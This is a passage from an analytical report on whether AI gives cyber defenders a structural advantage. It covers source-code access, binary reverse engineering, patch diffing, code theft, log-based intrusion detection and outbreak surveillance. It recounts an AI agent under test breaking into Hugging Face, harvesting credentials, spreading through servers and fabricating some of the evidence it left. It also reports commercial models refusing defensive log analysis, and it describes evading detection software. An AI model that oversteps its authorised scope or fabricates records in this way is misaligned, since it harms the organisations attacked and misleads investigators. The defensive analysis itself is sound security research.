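The benchmark has two further problems as a measure of λ. When agents solve nearly every task without the code, access to it can raise their scores only slightly, even if it would help greatly on harder software. The tasks are also public, so a model may have learned about them in training, and an agent tested without the code may in effect remember some of it. Dhakal and colleagues changed the hidden text for each run, but this doesn't remove a model's general knowledge of how a task works.

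The rise from 67% to 92% shows that better models make many simple web flaws easy to find from outside. With GPT-5.5, Codex solved every task that involved reading another user's data through a missing permission check, the type of flaw in the hospital's portal. *AEGIS* predicts that the advantage of source code will narrow, which looks right for such flaws, but the evidence doesn't show the same for complicated software.

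*CyberGym* (2025) is a benchmark of more than a thousand flaws that people had already found in real software. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) explains that its four levels of difficulty vary only the hints the agent gets, not its access to source code. In the standard version, the agent gets the code and a description of the flaw and has to produce an input that crashes the program. Higher levels add details of the crash and then the developers' fix. CyberGym therefore can't be used to estimate λ, though the hints do resemble another privileged input, a bug report that the developers haven't published yet.

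*AgentCyberRange* (2026) similarly varies the hints given to agents attacking websites. At the hardest level, an agent gets only the site's address. Easier levels add the vulnerable pages, and then the type of flaw on each. David and Gervais's earlier study, *Multi-Agent Penetration Testing AI for the Web* (2025), included tests with source code and tests without it, but on different programs.

### Who can read which software

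The advantage a defender gets from source code also depends on whether outsiders can see it. The hospital uses four kinds of software, and outsiders can study each to a different extent.

| Kind of software | Example at the hospital | Who has the source code | What an outsider can study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open source | The web server under the portal | Everyone | The source code |
| Shipped binary | The patients' phone app | The vendor | A copy of the compiled program |
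| Program that runs only on the owner's servers | The portal itself | The hospital or its vendor | The program's responses |
| Custom software for one organization | A tool that plans one ward's shifts | The hospital | Often nothing |

For open source, λ is 1 because the maintainers' AI model reads the same files as an attacker's. *Securing Open Source in the Age of AI* (Aniszczyk, Wheeler and Robinson, 2026), a guide for maintainers, describes AI's ability to find flaws as both an enormous opportunity and a growing burden for open-source projects. The Atlantic Council, a US think tank, reports that Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and made 23,019 findings, 6,202 of which it estimated to be of high or critical severity.

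The main information that only maintainers have is the list of flaws people have reported to them privately, such as the twelve vulnerabilities that were awaiting curl's next release. The list is valuable only until the release, and anyone can find the same flaws independently before then.

Open-source code stays public when a company puts it inside a closed product. In *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, the security writer Schneier (2026) expects attackers to target open-source software most, including libraries inside proprietary programs, because flaws are easier to find in source code. The hospital's advantage is limited to the code its developers wrote and to knowing how that code uses public libraries.

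Schneier thinks AI will soon be able to find flaws in shipped binaries without the source code. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview has already found such flaws in closed-source browsers and operating systems.

Programs that run only on the owner's servers come closest to the conditions that David and Gervais tested. Unless somebody steals the code, the owner's access to it should help most with these programs. But the web results suggest that the advantage is modest for common website flaws and much larger for flaws that give few outward signs.

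Custom software is even harder for attackers to study if only a few employees have access to it. Schneier expects custom software to become far more common because AI can write "instant software", programs made on demand that the user may then delete. Attackers generally won't have a copy to analyze, a flaw in a short-lived program won't last long, and an attack on one organization's program won't work on another's. But he also expects many of these programs to stay in use for a long time, and says attackers will be able to download any that people upload to shared libraries.

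Schneier describes his essay as optimistic speculation, and he acknowledges that AI-written programs are currently full of flaws, partly because the people who ask for them often don't understand security. Attackers without a copy of the code could also ask the same AI model to write a similar shift planner many times and learn which mistakes it tends to make, though this would only show them what to try first.

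Hidden code may also have had very little testing. In the earlier illustration, the attacker expects to find 1.8 flaws in a public program that has had 10,000 hours of testing. If a hidden program of the same initial quality has had only 100 hours, the attacker expects to find about nine with the same effort, even at λ = 13. A shift planner is a small program and would have fewer flaws, but the hospital would still be wrong to rely on keeping it hidden. Because the hospital has the source code, it can run an agent on the program before the ward starts using it.

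## How attackers manage without the source code

Keeping source code private helps its owner only while outsiders have no good substitute for it. An attacker can reconstruct a program's logic from its binary, compare a patch with the previous version, probe the running service, or steal the code. Each method requires different access, so an attacker who can decompile a hospital's phone app may not be able to do the same with its web portal, whose code stays on the server.

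| Route | What the attacker needs first | What it reaches at the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding from the binary | A copy of the program | The phone app and other shipped software |
| Comparing a patch | The versions before and after the fix | The phone app and the open-source web server |
| Probing the live service | A connection, and often an account | The portal, and the shift planner only from inside the network |
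| Stealing the code | A way into the developers' systems | Any of the closed programs |

### Rebuilding a program from its binary

Compiling a program removes most of what helps a person read it, including comments and function names. A *decompiler* recovers rough source code from the binary, but with names like FUN_00130550 in place of the originals. Working out what each function does used to take an expert days or weeks, and AI models can now do part of that work.

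Anthropic has made the strongest public claim that AI can find flaws in software without its source code. Carlini and colleagues had Mythos Preview reconstruct plausible source code from a closed-source program's binary. They then gave agents both the reconstruction and the binary, and asked them to look for flaws in the reconstruction and check them against the binary. They report finding flaws in closed-source browsers and operating systems this way, including some that could crash servers remotely and others that gave the researchers full control of a smartphone.

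The claim is plausible, but it is little help in estimating λ. Carlini and colleagues don't report how often the method failed, and they didn't run the same search with the real source code. They withheld the details because the vendors hadn't fixed the flaws yet, and instead published cryptographic fingerprints of two reports, which will let readers confirm later that the reports already existed in April 2026. Closed browsers also contain a lot of public code. Microsoft Edge, for example, uses the same open-source V8 engine as Chrome, and Anthropic doesn't specify in its account whether any of the flaws were in shared code.

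Zheng, Jana and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*, come closest to the missing comparison. They collected 20 known flaws from ten open-source projects, all flaws in which the program reads or writes beyond the memory set aside for it. With the source code, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, found seven of them, but only five when it was given extra instructions on reviewing code. A version that worked on the binaries with reverse-engineering tools also found five. By the formula in the previous section, λ is 1.5 if the binary result is compared with the better source result and 1 if it is compared with the other.

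These values are far below the 13 implied by David and Gervais's results for network services in C. This is probably because their outsiders could only send requests to a running program, whereas Zheng and colleagues' agent had the binary and could take it apart. Having the binary may therefore make up for most of what an attacker loses by not having the source.

The exact figures are not very reliable. A difference of two flaws out of 20 could be chance. The binary agent had instructions written for this type of flaw, while the source agents had general instructions or none. Zheng and colleagues also compiled the programs without optimization, a step that rearranges code to run faster and makes the binary harder to follow. Most shipped software is optimized, so λ is probably higher for it.

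The choice of tool mattered much more than access to the source code. Zheng and colleagues' system, Veritas, found 18 of the 20 flaws from the binaries alone. It traces how outside input travels through the program, asks a model about each suspicious path, and then runs the program to test the model's answer. On the seven program versions where the researchers checked every candidate, Veritas raised no false alarms, while the general agent raised 10 on the binaries and plain Claude Code raised 186 with the source. Nobody has tested a version of Veritas that can read source code, so owners might gain just as much from a specialized tool.

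In other tests from early 2026, general agents were unreliable on binaries. Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026), in *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries*, planted backdoors in network programs and asked agents to locate them. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, solved 49% of the tasks. In one program it found the planted code, which ran any command an outsider sent, but dismissed it as a normal feature. Across all models, 28% of the tests on clean binaries produced a false alarm, though this rate varied a lot between models. On the benchmark's results page, Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, Gemini 3.1 Pro found 49% of the backdoors with a false-alarm rate of 17%, and a version of GPT-5.2 found 46% with no false alarms.

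Backdoors are deliberate, so this benchmark is more relevant to a hospital checking a vendor's software than to an attacker looking for mistakes. Being able to work from a binary helps the hospital, which often doesn't have the source code either.

#### Limits that more computing power doesn't remove

Extra attempts helped David and Gervais's agents less than the formula for λ implies. *Reveree* (2026), by Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues, found that bigger budgets also do little for reverse engineering. It tested nine models on 88 puzzles in which an agent must recover a secret from a binary. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, solved 62%. On hard puzzles, agents typically mapped the program's structure but failed to understand its logic. When the researchers raised the spending limit for 28 puzzles on which Opus 4.7 had run out of money, the model solved only 14% of them.

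A better model may solve puzzles that a bigger budget doesn't help with. Opus 4.7 solved about ten percentage points more of the puzzles than Opus 4.5. But GPT-5.4 did slightly worse than GPT-5, so newer models aren't always better at this. Some of the puzzles were easier than they looked, because models could answer many of the public ones from the description alone.

The same concern applies to the other benchmarks, because Zheng's and Grabowski's teams built their binaries from open-source programs whose code the models may have read in training. An attacker facing private code wouldn't have that help. *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (2026) avoids the problem by using 262 programs written from scratch, averaging about 17,000 lines. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 4.69 out of 6 on tasks that involve working out what the programs do. Familiarity with the code therefore can't fully explain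 AI's success with binaries, although understanding a program is only part of finding a flaw in it.

Vendors can also deliberately make a binary hard to understand (*obfuscation*) or add code that interferes with analysis tools. These protections lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's average score to 2.50 and brought weaker models close to zero. But more than half of the 44 techniques tested had no public implementation, so the models had probably never seen them. These techniques may work less well once attackers have studied them.

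The security company Quarkslab tested a customer's claim that AI had made obfuscation obsolete. It gave agents increasingly protected binaries and asked them to recover hidden text. It concluded that the customer was "not right, but not entirely wrong either".

### Comparing a patch with the version before it

An attacker who has the versions of a program from before and after a security patch can compare them. The differences often show where the flaw was. This is only useful against people who haven't installed the patch, but there may be many of them.

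Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *CyberBinGym*, tested how well agents find and exploit flaws without source code. Each of their 100 tasks came from a real flaw in an open-source project. The agent received the program's binary before and after the fix, with no description of the flaw. It had to find an input that crashed the old version in the expected way but left the new one running. Separately, it had to break into a service running the old version and retrieve a secret. The researchers checked the successful runs by hand to exclude agents that had cheated.

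OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.6 found the flaw in 88 tasks and completed the break-in for 20. Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 found 85 flaws and completed 6 break-ins. Kimi K3, an open-weight model, found 64 but never broke in. A Codex run took about two hours and cost $28 on average, or roughly $140 per working exploit when failed runs are included.

To see how much the patch contributed, Wijayadi and colleagues ran Codex on 20 of the tasks with only the old binary. It found the flaw in 55% of them, compared with 90% when it also had the patched version, and its break-in rate was 10% instead of 25%. Under the formula for λ, either pair of figures means that an attacker without the patch needs nearly three times as many attempts. In these small samples, the patch helped an attacker about as much as the source code did in David and Gervais's experiment.

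Having the patched program helps an agent find the flaw in the old version and confirm that an attack exploits it. In one task, comparing the two versions showed that the fix recalculated a pointer after a block of memory had grown, so Codex could see exactly what was wrong with the old version. An agent can also use the patched program to check that a crash really comes from the flaw it is targeting. Sometimes Codex decided that the repaired flaw wasn't worth attacking and looked for a different one.

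A criminal would do worse than these figures in some respects. The main test used binaries compiled without several protections that developers commonly switch on. Codex broke into 20 of these programs, but into only two of those 20 after Wijayadi and colleagues rebuilt them with the protections on. Chance and technical failures explain some of the drop. The main experiments also ran with the models' safeguards disabled under trusted-access programs, so an ordinary customer might run into refusals.

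Developers of open-source software publish their code changes, so an attacker doesn't have to compare binaries. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, gave Mythos Preview vulnerable versions of the V8 engine together with the patches for 41 flaws. It gained full control of the engine's process for 21 of them. No other model did this in the standard test, though one did so for two flaws when run with specialized software. In Anthropic's earlier work on the Linux kernel, Mythos Preview chose 40 known flaws that looked exploitable and wrote working exploits for more than half.

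A defender who uses AI to find more flaws in a shipped app also publishes more patches. Attackers can study each patch for clues to the flaw it fixes, then exploit that flaw against users who haven't updated. A hospital that fixes its own portal avoids both problems, because the fix stays on its server and nobody keeps running the old version.

Public records show little sign of this so far. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) examined a decade of vulnerability data, including more than 300,000 entries in the public catalog of known flaws. The number of flaws disclosed in 2026 more than doubled, but the time from disclosure to attack had not changed noticeably. This is reassuring about the pace of attacks so far, but it is weaker evidence about what attackers can do, because public records include only the attacks that somebody noticed, and few people had had access to the strongest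 models.

### Probing a live service

The portal runs only on the hospital's own servers, so an outsider has no binary to take apart or patch to compare. They can still learn a lot by using the portal. The vendor Transmit Security lists what a model can observe from outside, including the format of the data the site exchanges with the browser, the steps for recovering an account, and how the site treats different kinds of users. The model can then choose each new request based on the response to the previous one.

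XBOW, whose test of Mythos Preview appeared in the previous section, also tested an agent without the live site and without the source code. *Mythos for Offensive Security* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that removing the live site reduced the agent's success more than removing the code did, even though every flaw in the test was visible in the code. An outsider who can reach the portal therefore already has the more valuable of the two inputs. XBOW sells tests of live sites, so it benefits from this conclusion, and the test used open-source applications that the model may have known. Still, the result fits with the modest λ of 2.3 that David and Gervais's web services imply.

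λ doesn't capture another advantage the hospital has on its own servers. An attacker who probes the portal has to send every request to the hospital, which can limit how many it answers and block visitors who behave oddly. If the attacker has a binary instead, they can search it unnoticed, as fast as they can pay for computing power.

In the earlier illustration, with 10,000 hours of testing by the defender, 2,000 by the attacker and λ = 2.3, the attacker expects to find 0.8 flaws. If AI multiplies both sides' testing by 100, the number stays at 0.8. But if the hospital limits requests so that the attacker still gets only 2,000 hours, the number falls below 0.01. In the program with equally rare flaws, where more testing by the defender achieves very little, the limit keeps the attacker at about 0.9 flaws instead of 87.

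In practice, attackers could partly get around the limit. They can spread their requests over thousands of addresses and pose as ordinary patients, whom the hospital has to let in. Attackers with a stronger model can also learn more from each response, so 2,000 hours of probing in 2027 may reveal much more than 2,000 hours today. And if the hospital's portal is based on an open-source product, attackers can practice on their own copy and send the hospital only the final attack.

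### Stealing the code

Stealing the source code immediately reduces λ to 1 for the stolen version. This works on any closed program, including the shift planner that nobody outside the hospital can reach. The attacker first has to break into the developers' systems, but may need only one developer's account to do so.

In October 2025, F5, whose BIG-IP products manage and protect traffic for many large organizations, disclosed that a state-backed group had had long-term access to its systems. The group had downloaded some of BIG-IP's source code and information about flaws that F5 was still working on. F5 said it knew of no critical flaws among them and no attacks that used them. The US cybersecurity agency CISA nonetheless ordered federal agencies to update their F5 products, and warned that the group could analyze the code to find new flaws and develop exploits.

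The information about unfixed flaws was probably the more urgent problem, because the thieves could use it without searching for flaws themselves. It became much less useful as customers installed the updates F5 released with the announcement. The source code will stay useful for longer. F5's customers already had BIG-IP in binary form, so a determined attacker could have reverse engineered it anyway, but the theft made that unnecessary. Thieves once needed a team of specialists to understand a large stolen codebase. With AI agents that can review thousands of files in parallel, a group with few specialists could learn much more from it.

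Stolen code can also help a thief reach other systems. In 2022, attackers took source code and technical information from the password manager LastPass. They used this to target an employee, obtained keys to the company's cloud storage and copied a backup of customers' password vaults. They did not need a flaw in the LastPass product to do this.

### Should open projects close their code?

If AI makes public code easier to attack, a maintainer may want to make the repository private. The case for this is strongest for new code, because a closed repository hides which parts are new and how the developers fixed each flaw. An attacker who scans thousands of public projects for easy targets would also have to skip this one or put more work into it.

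Closing the repository doesn't protect code that is already public. Anyone who copied it can keep searching the old version, and many of its flaws will still be in the new one. The project may also lose outside researchers like those who report flaws in curl, and organizations that use the software can no longer review the source code with AI before they install it.

In the formula from the earlier illustration, the number of flaws an attacker finds depends on λ multiplied by D, the defender's hours of testing. Closing the code raises λ but may lower D, so over time it helps the defender only if λ rises by a larger factor than D falls. If outsiders do half of a project's testing and all of them leave, λ has to be more than 2 for closing the code to help.

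By that standard, closing the code of an app that users download looks like a mistake if its λ is near the 1 to 1.5 in Zheng and colleagues' comparison. Closing the code would help a web service with a λ of 2.3 only a little. It would help a lot for software more like David and Gervais's network services in C, with a λ of 13, provided that attackers couldn't get the binary. A maintainer who can replace the lost testing with AI reviews needs a smaller increase in λ for closing the code to be worthwhile, so closing is more attractive to a well-funded company than to a volunteer project.

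Programs that have never left their owner's servers are therefore the most likely to keep a high λ as models improve. Even for these programs, λ will probably stay high only for flaws that give few outward signs. Custom internal tools are even harder to reach, but a lack of testing may cancel out that advantage. Shipped software is in the weakest position of the closed programs because its λ depends on how hard a binary is to understand, and AI models have been getting better at understanding binaries.

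## Logs and network data in detecting attacks

Detecting intruders looks like the best candidate for a structural advantage for defenders, provided that AI can turn logs into a warning early enough for somebody to act on it. Logs describe events on particular machines, so an outsider can't reconstruct them from a product that many organizations share. For example, an attacker can work out much of the code of a hospital's phone app from its binary, but not who logged in to the hospital's network last night.

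### From events to a response

Many large organizations have a *security operations center*, a team that monitors their computers and networks and responds to attacks. The team starts by collecting data on events such as logins, opened files, incoming emails and connections to outside addresses. Lohn points out that defenders usually throw some of this data away to keep the volume manageable. An AI system can read more than people can, so the team can keep more of it.

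Software learns what is normal for each account and machine. Suppose a nurse opens about 60 patient records a day, give or take 10. If an intruder uses the nurse's account to open 5,000 records in one night, the software can detect it immediately. Five extra records a day wouldn't stand out on any single day. But the nurse's average over 36 days normally varies by only about 1.7 (10/√36), so five extra a day is three times the normal variation. By that time the intruder has 180 records. If they take only one extra record a day, the hospital needs 900 days of logs to be equally sure.

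These numbers are invented, and no nurse's habits stay the same for 900 days. But they illustrate Lohn's point, taken from signal detection theory, that there are mathematical limits on what a defender can notice and on how aggressive an attacker can be without being noticed. A thief who wants to go unnoticed has to work slowly, even when the monitoring is imperfect.

The software also links signals that mean little separately. Suppose the hospital has 5,000 staff accounts and watches each for a login from a new device, access to unfamiliar folders and a large upload to an outside address. Each of these happens innocently to 1% of accounts on a given day, and an intruder has an 80% chance of triggering each one. If the signals are independent, the hospital can choose between these rules:

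| When the software raises an alarm | False alarms | Chance of catching the intruder |
|---|---|---|
| Any one signal | About 150 a day | 99% |
| Any two signals on the same account | 1.5 a day | 90% |
| All three signals on the same account | One every 200 days | 51% |

Linking two independent signals would remove 99% of the false alarms and miss few intruders, but real signals aren't independent. A doctor who moves to another ward and gets a new laptop, for example, triggers two at once. *OrgForge-IT* (2026) tests whether AI can find malicious employees in artificial logs. It cites research in which systems that linked email, server and network activity raised substantially fewer false alarms than systems that watched one source, and its own results fit this pattern.

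An analyst then has to investigate the alarm. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes how researchers spent about fourteen months in a university's security operations center while building an AI assistant for it. The analysts needed formal procedures as well as knowledge of the university's systems, users and recurring alerts. Some of the privileged information is therefore what the analysts know, and the logs don't contain it. Most of the analysts were students who stayed for one or two years, so the center regularly loses this knowledge unless somebody records it.

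Finally, the team contains the intruder by disconnecting machines and canceling stolen passwords. Lohn notes that defenders can also set up delays in advance to slow an attacker, such as holding large file transfers until a person approves them. After containing the intruder, defenders can share what they learned. A technique that one organization discovers can reach many others through an automatic antivirus update.

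### What attackers can do with the same skill

Detection comes closer than code review to meeting the fourth condition, because attackers have little use for a model that spots intruders in someone else's network. Their main use for it would be to avoid being spotted.

Attackers can buy the same detection software that many organizations use. The newsletter tl;dr sec's *OpenAI and Hugging Face, Accelerating EDR Evasion, Google's Mantis* mentions work that used language models to extract the detection logic from software of this kind, which monitors individual computers. An attacker who knows that logic can privately adjust an attack until the software no longer detects it. Similarly, a criminal could use a model that recognizes fraudulent emails to pick the most genuine-looking of ten drafts. But an attacker can't test against a hospital's own record of what each nurse normally does, because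 that record isn't included in the software.

Once intruders are inside the network, they may be able to read the logs. They could then learn the network better than its owners, as Rob Joyce's NSA team did in the account Lohn uses as a counterexample. An intruder could use the hospital's logs to learn when the administrators work and which accounts have wide access, and then imitate those accounts. But the hospital can also record when someone opens the logs, and an administrator who suddenly reads months of login history should trigger an alarm.

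An attacker can also try to deceive the detecting model. Lohn warns that AI models can miss real things and detect things that aren't there, and that there have historically been more ways to deceive more capable models. This matters most if the model can act without approval. An attacker who can't break into the portal could fake signs of a break-in so that the hospital's own AI system shuts the portal down.

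### Watching openly, with computing power on the spot

Lohn argues that defenders can observe more than intruders partly because they don't have to hide. A defender can scan every machine in a hospital as long as the scans don't slow the machines down too much. His argument about local computing power also relies on the intruder's need to hide, since an intruder who wants to use a large model has to exchange data with it from inside the hospital's network, where the traffic could be detected.

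In a blog post, AgentLair (2026) quotes the network-security company ExtraHop as calling an AI agent's constant traffic to its model "easier to spot" than the signals intruders traditionally send to their controllers. This is a vendor's claim, and it would be less true in an organization where hundreds of employees use the same AI service.

According to Lohn, the defender's advantage in computing power applies only on the parts of the network that the defender controls. The side with the better model also doesn't necessarily win, because hiding inside a running program is a different task from finding what is hidden there. He therefore expects that researchers will have to compare the two sides task by task.

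In *Beyond Success Rate* (July 2026), Kassianik, Nelson and Singer gave the same AI models attack and defense tasks and tracked what each run cost. The attack tasks were 39 hacking puzzles from the Cybench benchmark. The defense tasks came from BOTS v1, a training exercise from the log-analysis company Splunk, in which the models searched logs to answer 31 questions about a defaced website and a ransomware attack.

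Raising the spending limit for DeepSeek v4 Flash, an open-weight model, helped it more with attack than with defense. When the limit rose from $0.80 to $2.10 per attempt, its success rate on attack tasks rose from 76% to 86%. On the defense tasks, doubling the limit from $2.10 to $4.20 raised its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%. The defense test started from the higher limit, where extra money may help less on any task, so the comparison isn't quite fair. But the strongest models also came close to their best defensive results within about 20 searches and other tool calls.

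If this holds more generally, a powerful computer on site adds little to a single investigation. It would still be valuable for investigating every alert, including the many that a human team has to skip.

### How well AI investigates

*ExCyTIn-Bench* (Wu, Velazco and colleagues, 2025) is a more demanding test. The researchers simulated eight attacks, all modeled on real ones, against a fictional company that Microsoft uses to demonstrate its security products. The company's systems produced 57 tables of logs. For each attack, the researchers drew a graph linking every alert to the accounts, files and addresses involved in it. To write a question, they picked two alerts, gave the agent details of the first and asked for something connected to the second. The agent had to trace the connection between them by querying the database, without being told how the tables were organized.

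A correct answer to one of the 589 test questions scored 1. An agent that failed but reached the step before the answer scored 0.4, and one that reached only earlier steps scored less. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, averaged 0.606, and GPT-5.1 averaged 0.582. The much older GPT-4o averaged 0.293. Models have improved quickly at this task, so the newest ones would probably score higher.

Every question starts with an alert, so the benchmark tests how well a model investigates an attack, not whether it would notice one that nothing else had flagged. Wu and colleagues tried to approximate unflagged attacks by removing the alert tables, which lowered GPT-4o's score from 0.260 to 0.213. With only the alert tables, it scored 0.459. A higher score was expected because the questions came from those tables, but the result also shows how much irrelevant events hurt performance.

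Another result may help explain why attack and defense respond differently to more computing power. GPT-4o's score rose from 0.354 to 0.563 when it could try each question up to three times, but the retries relied on the benchmark to recognize a correct answer. An attacker's agent can often confirm success itself, for example by checking whether it has the file it tried to steal, while an analyst who blames the wrong account may never find out.

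#### The shortage of private logs

The same feature makes attack easier to train for. Attack also has more training material, because published exploits, public code and solved hacking puzzles are plentiful. Organizations rarely publish their logs because they contain personal data and reveal how the network works. This keeps the logs from attackers, but also from developers who could use them to train better detection models. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) calls for specialized models trained on structured security records, though its experiments did not include the noisy logs of real companies.

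The evidence so far doesn't establish that models will end up better at attack than at detection, though the worry is reasonable. In tests by Kassianik and colleagues, GPT-5.5 scored 94% on attack and 81% on defense, while Claude Opus 4.8 scored 76% on attack and 94% on defense. The attack and defense tasks were unrelated, so comparing these scores can't establish which skill is stronger. The defense scores may also be too high, because BOTS v1 has been public since 2017 and some models could answer many of its questions without opening the logs.

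Simulated companies like the one in ExCyTIn-Bench could supply some of the missing training data, and a security vendor could train on its customers' logs with their permission. But a simulation would have to include the clutter found in a real hospital's data, which is hard to reproduce.

#### Results from working security teams

The largest measured gains come from a Microsoft study, *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), which tested an AI agent that sorts emails employees have reported as suspicious. Analysts with the agent identified up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as a control group, and the accuracy of their verdicts improved by 77%. They also spent 53% more time on malicious emails and didn't simply approve the agent's verdict when it called an email malicious. This last finding doesn't cover the more dangerous mistake of accepting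 a verdict that a malicious email is harmless.

Bono works for Microsoft, which sells the agent. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of the research, cautions that a Microsoft trial of its Security Copilot product was an unblinded evaluation by the vendor and shouldn't be given the same weight as peer-reviewed evidence. Bono's result deserves similar caution. A randomized trial is still better evidence than most of what exists, but sorting reported emails is one of the simpler jobs in a security operations center.

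Other studies describe a more modest role for AI. The same survey summarizes a study of 45 analysts who sent 3,090 queries to GPT-4 over ten months. About 31% of the queries asked what a command did, and 22% asked for help with writing. The study didn't measure whether the analysts' investigations improved. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) cites an earlier case in which analysts made little use of a tool that explained its AI's conclusions, and the tool did not make them more accurate. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), a study of 25 people who work in or with these centers, identifies overreliance on language models as a central concern.

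### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the defender's side in unusual detail. The agent supplied a malicious dataset, which ran the attacker's code on a machine that processes datasets. The agent then took control of that machine, collected passwords and other credentials, and spread through several internal groups of servers over a weekend. OpenAI later disclosed that the agent ran on its own models, which it was testing for hacking ability.

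Hugging Face already used a language model to separate real signals from daily noise in its security telemetry. The company credits this system with first flagging the compromise by linking several signals. However, according to a later account, noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, nobody raised the alerts to the severity they deserved, so they were not connected while the attack was under way.

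Both accounts can be true if the system linked the signals but did so late. Hugging Face's list of repairs suggests this, since the company changed its alerting so that a serious signal now reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. The early signs were also faint. SANS, a security training organization, describes the agent's first exploration as a series of low-confidence probes. Hugging Face says the agent spent roughly two and a half days inside its systems, in a passage reproduced in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. The case is good evidence that AI can help detect such an intruder, but much weaker evidence that it does so in time to prevent damage.

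#### Reconstructing the attack

AI was more clearly useful after the attack. Hugging Face needed to work out from its log of the attacker's actions which credentials to replace and which systems to rebuild. Its analysis agents put the events in order, listed the credentials the intruder had touched and separated real damage from decoys. The company estimates that this took hours instead of days. The replay that accompanies Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) contains 17,613 actions between July 9 and 13, grouped into about 6,280 clusters. At one minute per action, a person would need more than 290 hours to read them.

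Some of this evidence came from outside the company's own telemetry. SC Media's *Dead drops in public* says the reconstruction combined Hugging Face's logs with records the agent left on an outside machine it had taken over and used as a base. A more careful attacker might have deleted those records. SANS adds that the agent made up part of the evidence it left behind, so investigators can't assume an AI attacker's notes are accurate.

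#### When the models refused

Hugging Face first tried to analyze the log with leading commercial models, which run on their developers' servers. This required submitting many real attack commands and exploits, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. noze names Claude Opus and Fable as the models that refused.

The safeguards don't block all defensive work. In the tests by Kassianik and colleagues, Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 attempts at the hacking puzzles, but refusals affected only 5 of its 93 log investigations. The log investigations probably triggered few refusals because they mostly involved searching for events, whereas Hugging Face had to show the models the attacker's own code. If so, safeguards are most likely to hinder defenders during a serious attack, when the evidence contains working exploits.

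Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. This also kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials from leaving the company. The case fits Lohn's argument about local resources, because Hugging Face had the computers and staff to run a large model at short notice, which a hospital without a security team probably wouldn't have.

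Hugging Face advises other defenders to have such a model tested and ready before an attack. It has a business interest in people using open models, but SANS makes the same recommendation. The refusals also matter for release policy, because early access to a model helps defenders little if they can't use it to analyze their evidence.

### Developers' records of how people use their models

AI developers can also record the requests, answers and tool use when customers run models on the developers' servers. Neither the attacker nor the victim has these records. They can reveal one customer's activity against several targets, while each target sees only the activity directed at it. Such records exposed an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025, in which the attackers used its coding agent, Claude Code.

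AgentLair suggests how such misuse might stand out. A programmer's agent mostly edits files and runs tests, while an attacker's agent probes networks, searches for credentials and works much faster. A developer could compare the two mixes of activity with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical mixes and 1 for mixes with nothing in common. If a customer's sessions are normally 70% editing, 25% testing and 5% network activity, a session with 60%, 30% and 10% scores about 0.01, while one with 10%, 5% and 85% scores about 0.55.

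A professional who tests networks with permission would also score about 0.55, so the developer still has to find out who the customer is and what they are allowed to do. Somebody must also check the records in time. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI was running the models itself and could watch them, but the victim's own logs led to a response before OpenAI's records did. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that when OpenAI finished its internal investigation and asked Hugging Face to cancel the stolen credentials, Hugging Face had already canceled them.

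Attackers can avoid these records by running an open-weight model on their own computers. When Hugging Face first disclosed the intrusion, it couldn't tell whether the attacker had used a hosted model or an open-weight one. As open-weight models improve, fewer serious attackers will need a hosted model, and developers will learn less from their records. The target's own logs will still help, because an intruder has to log in, open files and move data whichever model they use.

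## Patient records, DNA orders and payment data

A hospital can hunt for an intruder using only its own logs, but other threats leave traces in several organizations' records. An infection can spread through two hospitals and a nursing home, a customer can order DNA from more than one company, and a criminal can move stolen money through accounts at five banks. The four conditions for a structural advantage still apply, but the second is more complicated because each individual defender, like the attackers, lacks the full data.

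### Finding outbreaks in patient records

Health authorities often learn of an outbreak only after doctors confirm their diagnoses, which can require laboratory tests. Patients' records contain earlier hints. A doctor who suspects salmonella may order a test and prescribe a drug days before anyone enters the diagnosis.

In *AI-Enabled Diagnostic Prediction within Electronic Health Records to Enhance Biosurveillance* (2025), Goncalves, Cadena and colleagues tried to detect outbreaks earlier using the records of 4.5 million patients of Kaiser Permanente, which runs 21 hospitals and more than 200 clinics in Northern California. Their models predicted each patient's diagnosis from recent prescriptions, tests, notes and other entries. The researchers then added the confident predictions to the confirmed cases in each neighborhood and checked daily for clusters too large to be chance. For example,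 three confirmed salmonella cases in a neighborhood may not be unusual, but five more patients whose records look like salmonella would bring the count to eight and might trigger an alert.

In a replay of the years 2014 to 2022, the predictions helped detect 41 of 123 outbreaks between 1 and 24 days earlier, with 12 false alarms. The average gain was 2.5 days for shigellosis, a fast-moving gut infection, and over three weeks for syphilis. A live system would probably do somewhat worse, because the researchers set the alert thresholds using data from the same nine years and reported whichever of two models did better for each disease. They also counted an outbreak as real only if confirmed cases eventually revealed it, so the study can't show whether the method finds outbreaks that doctors miss.

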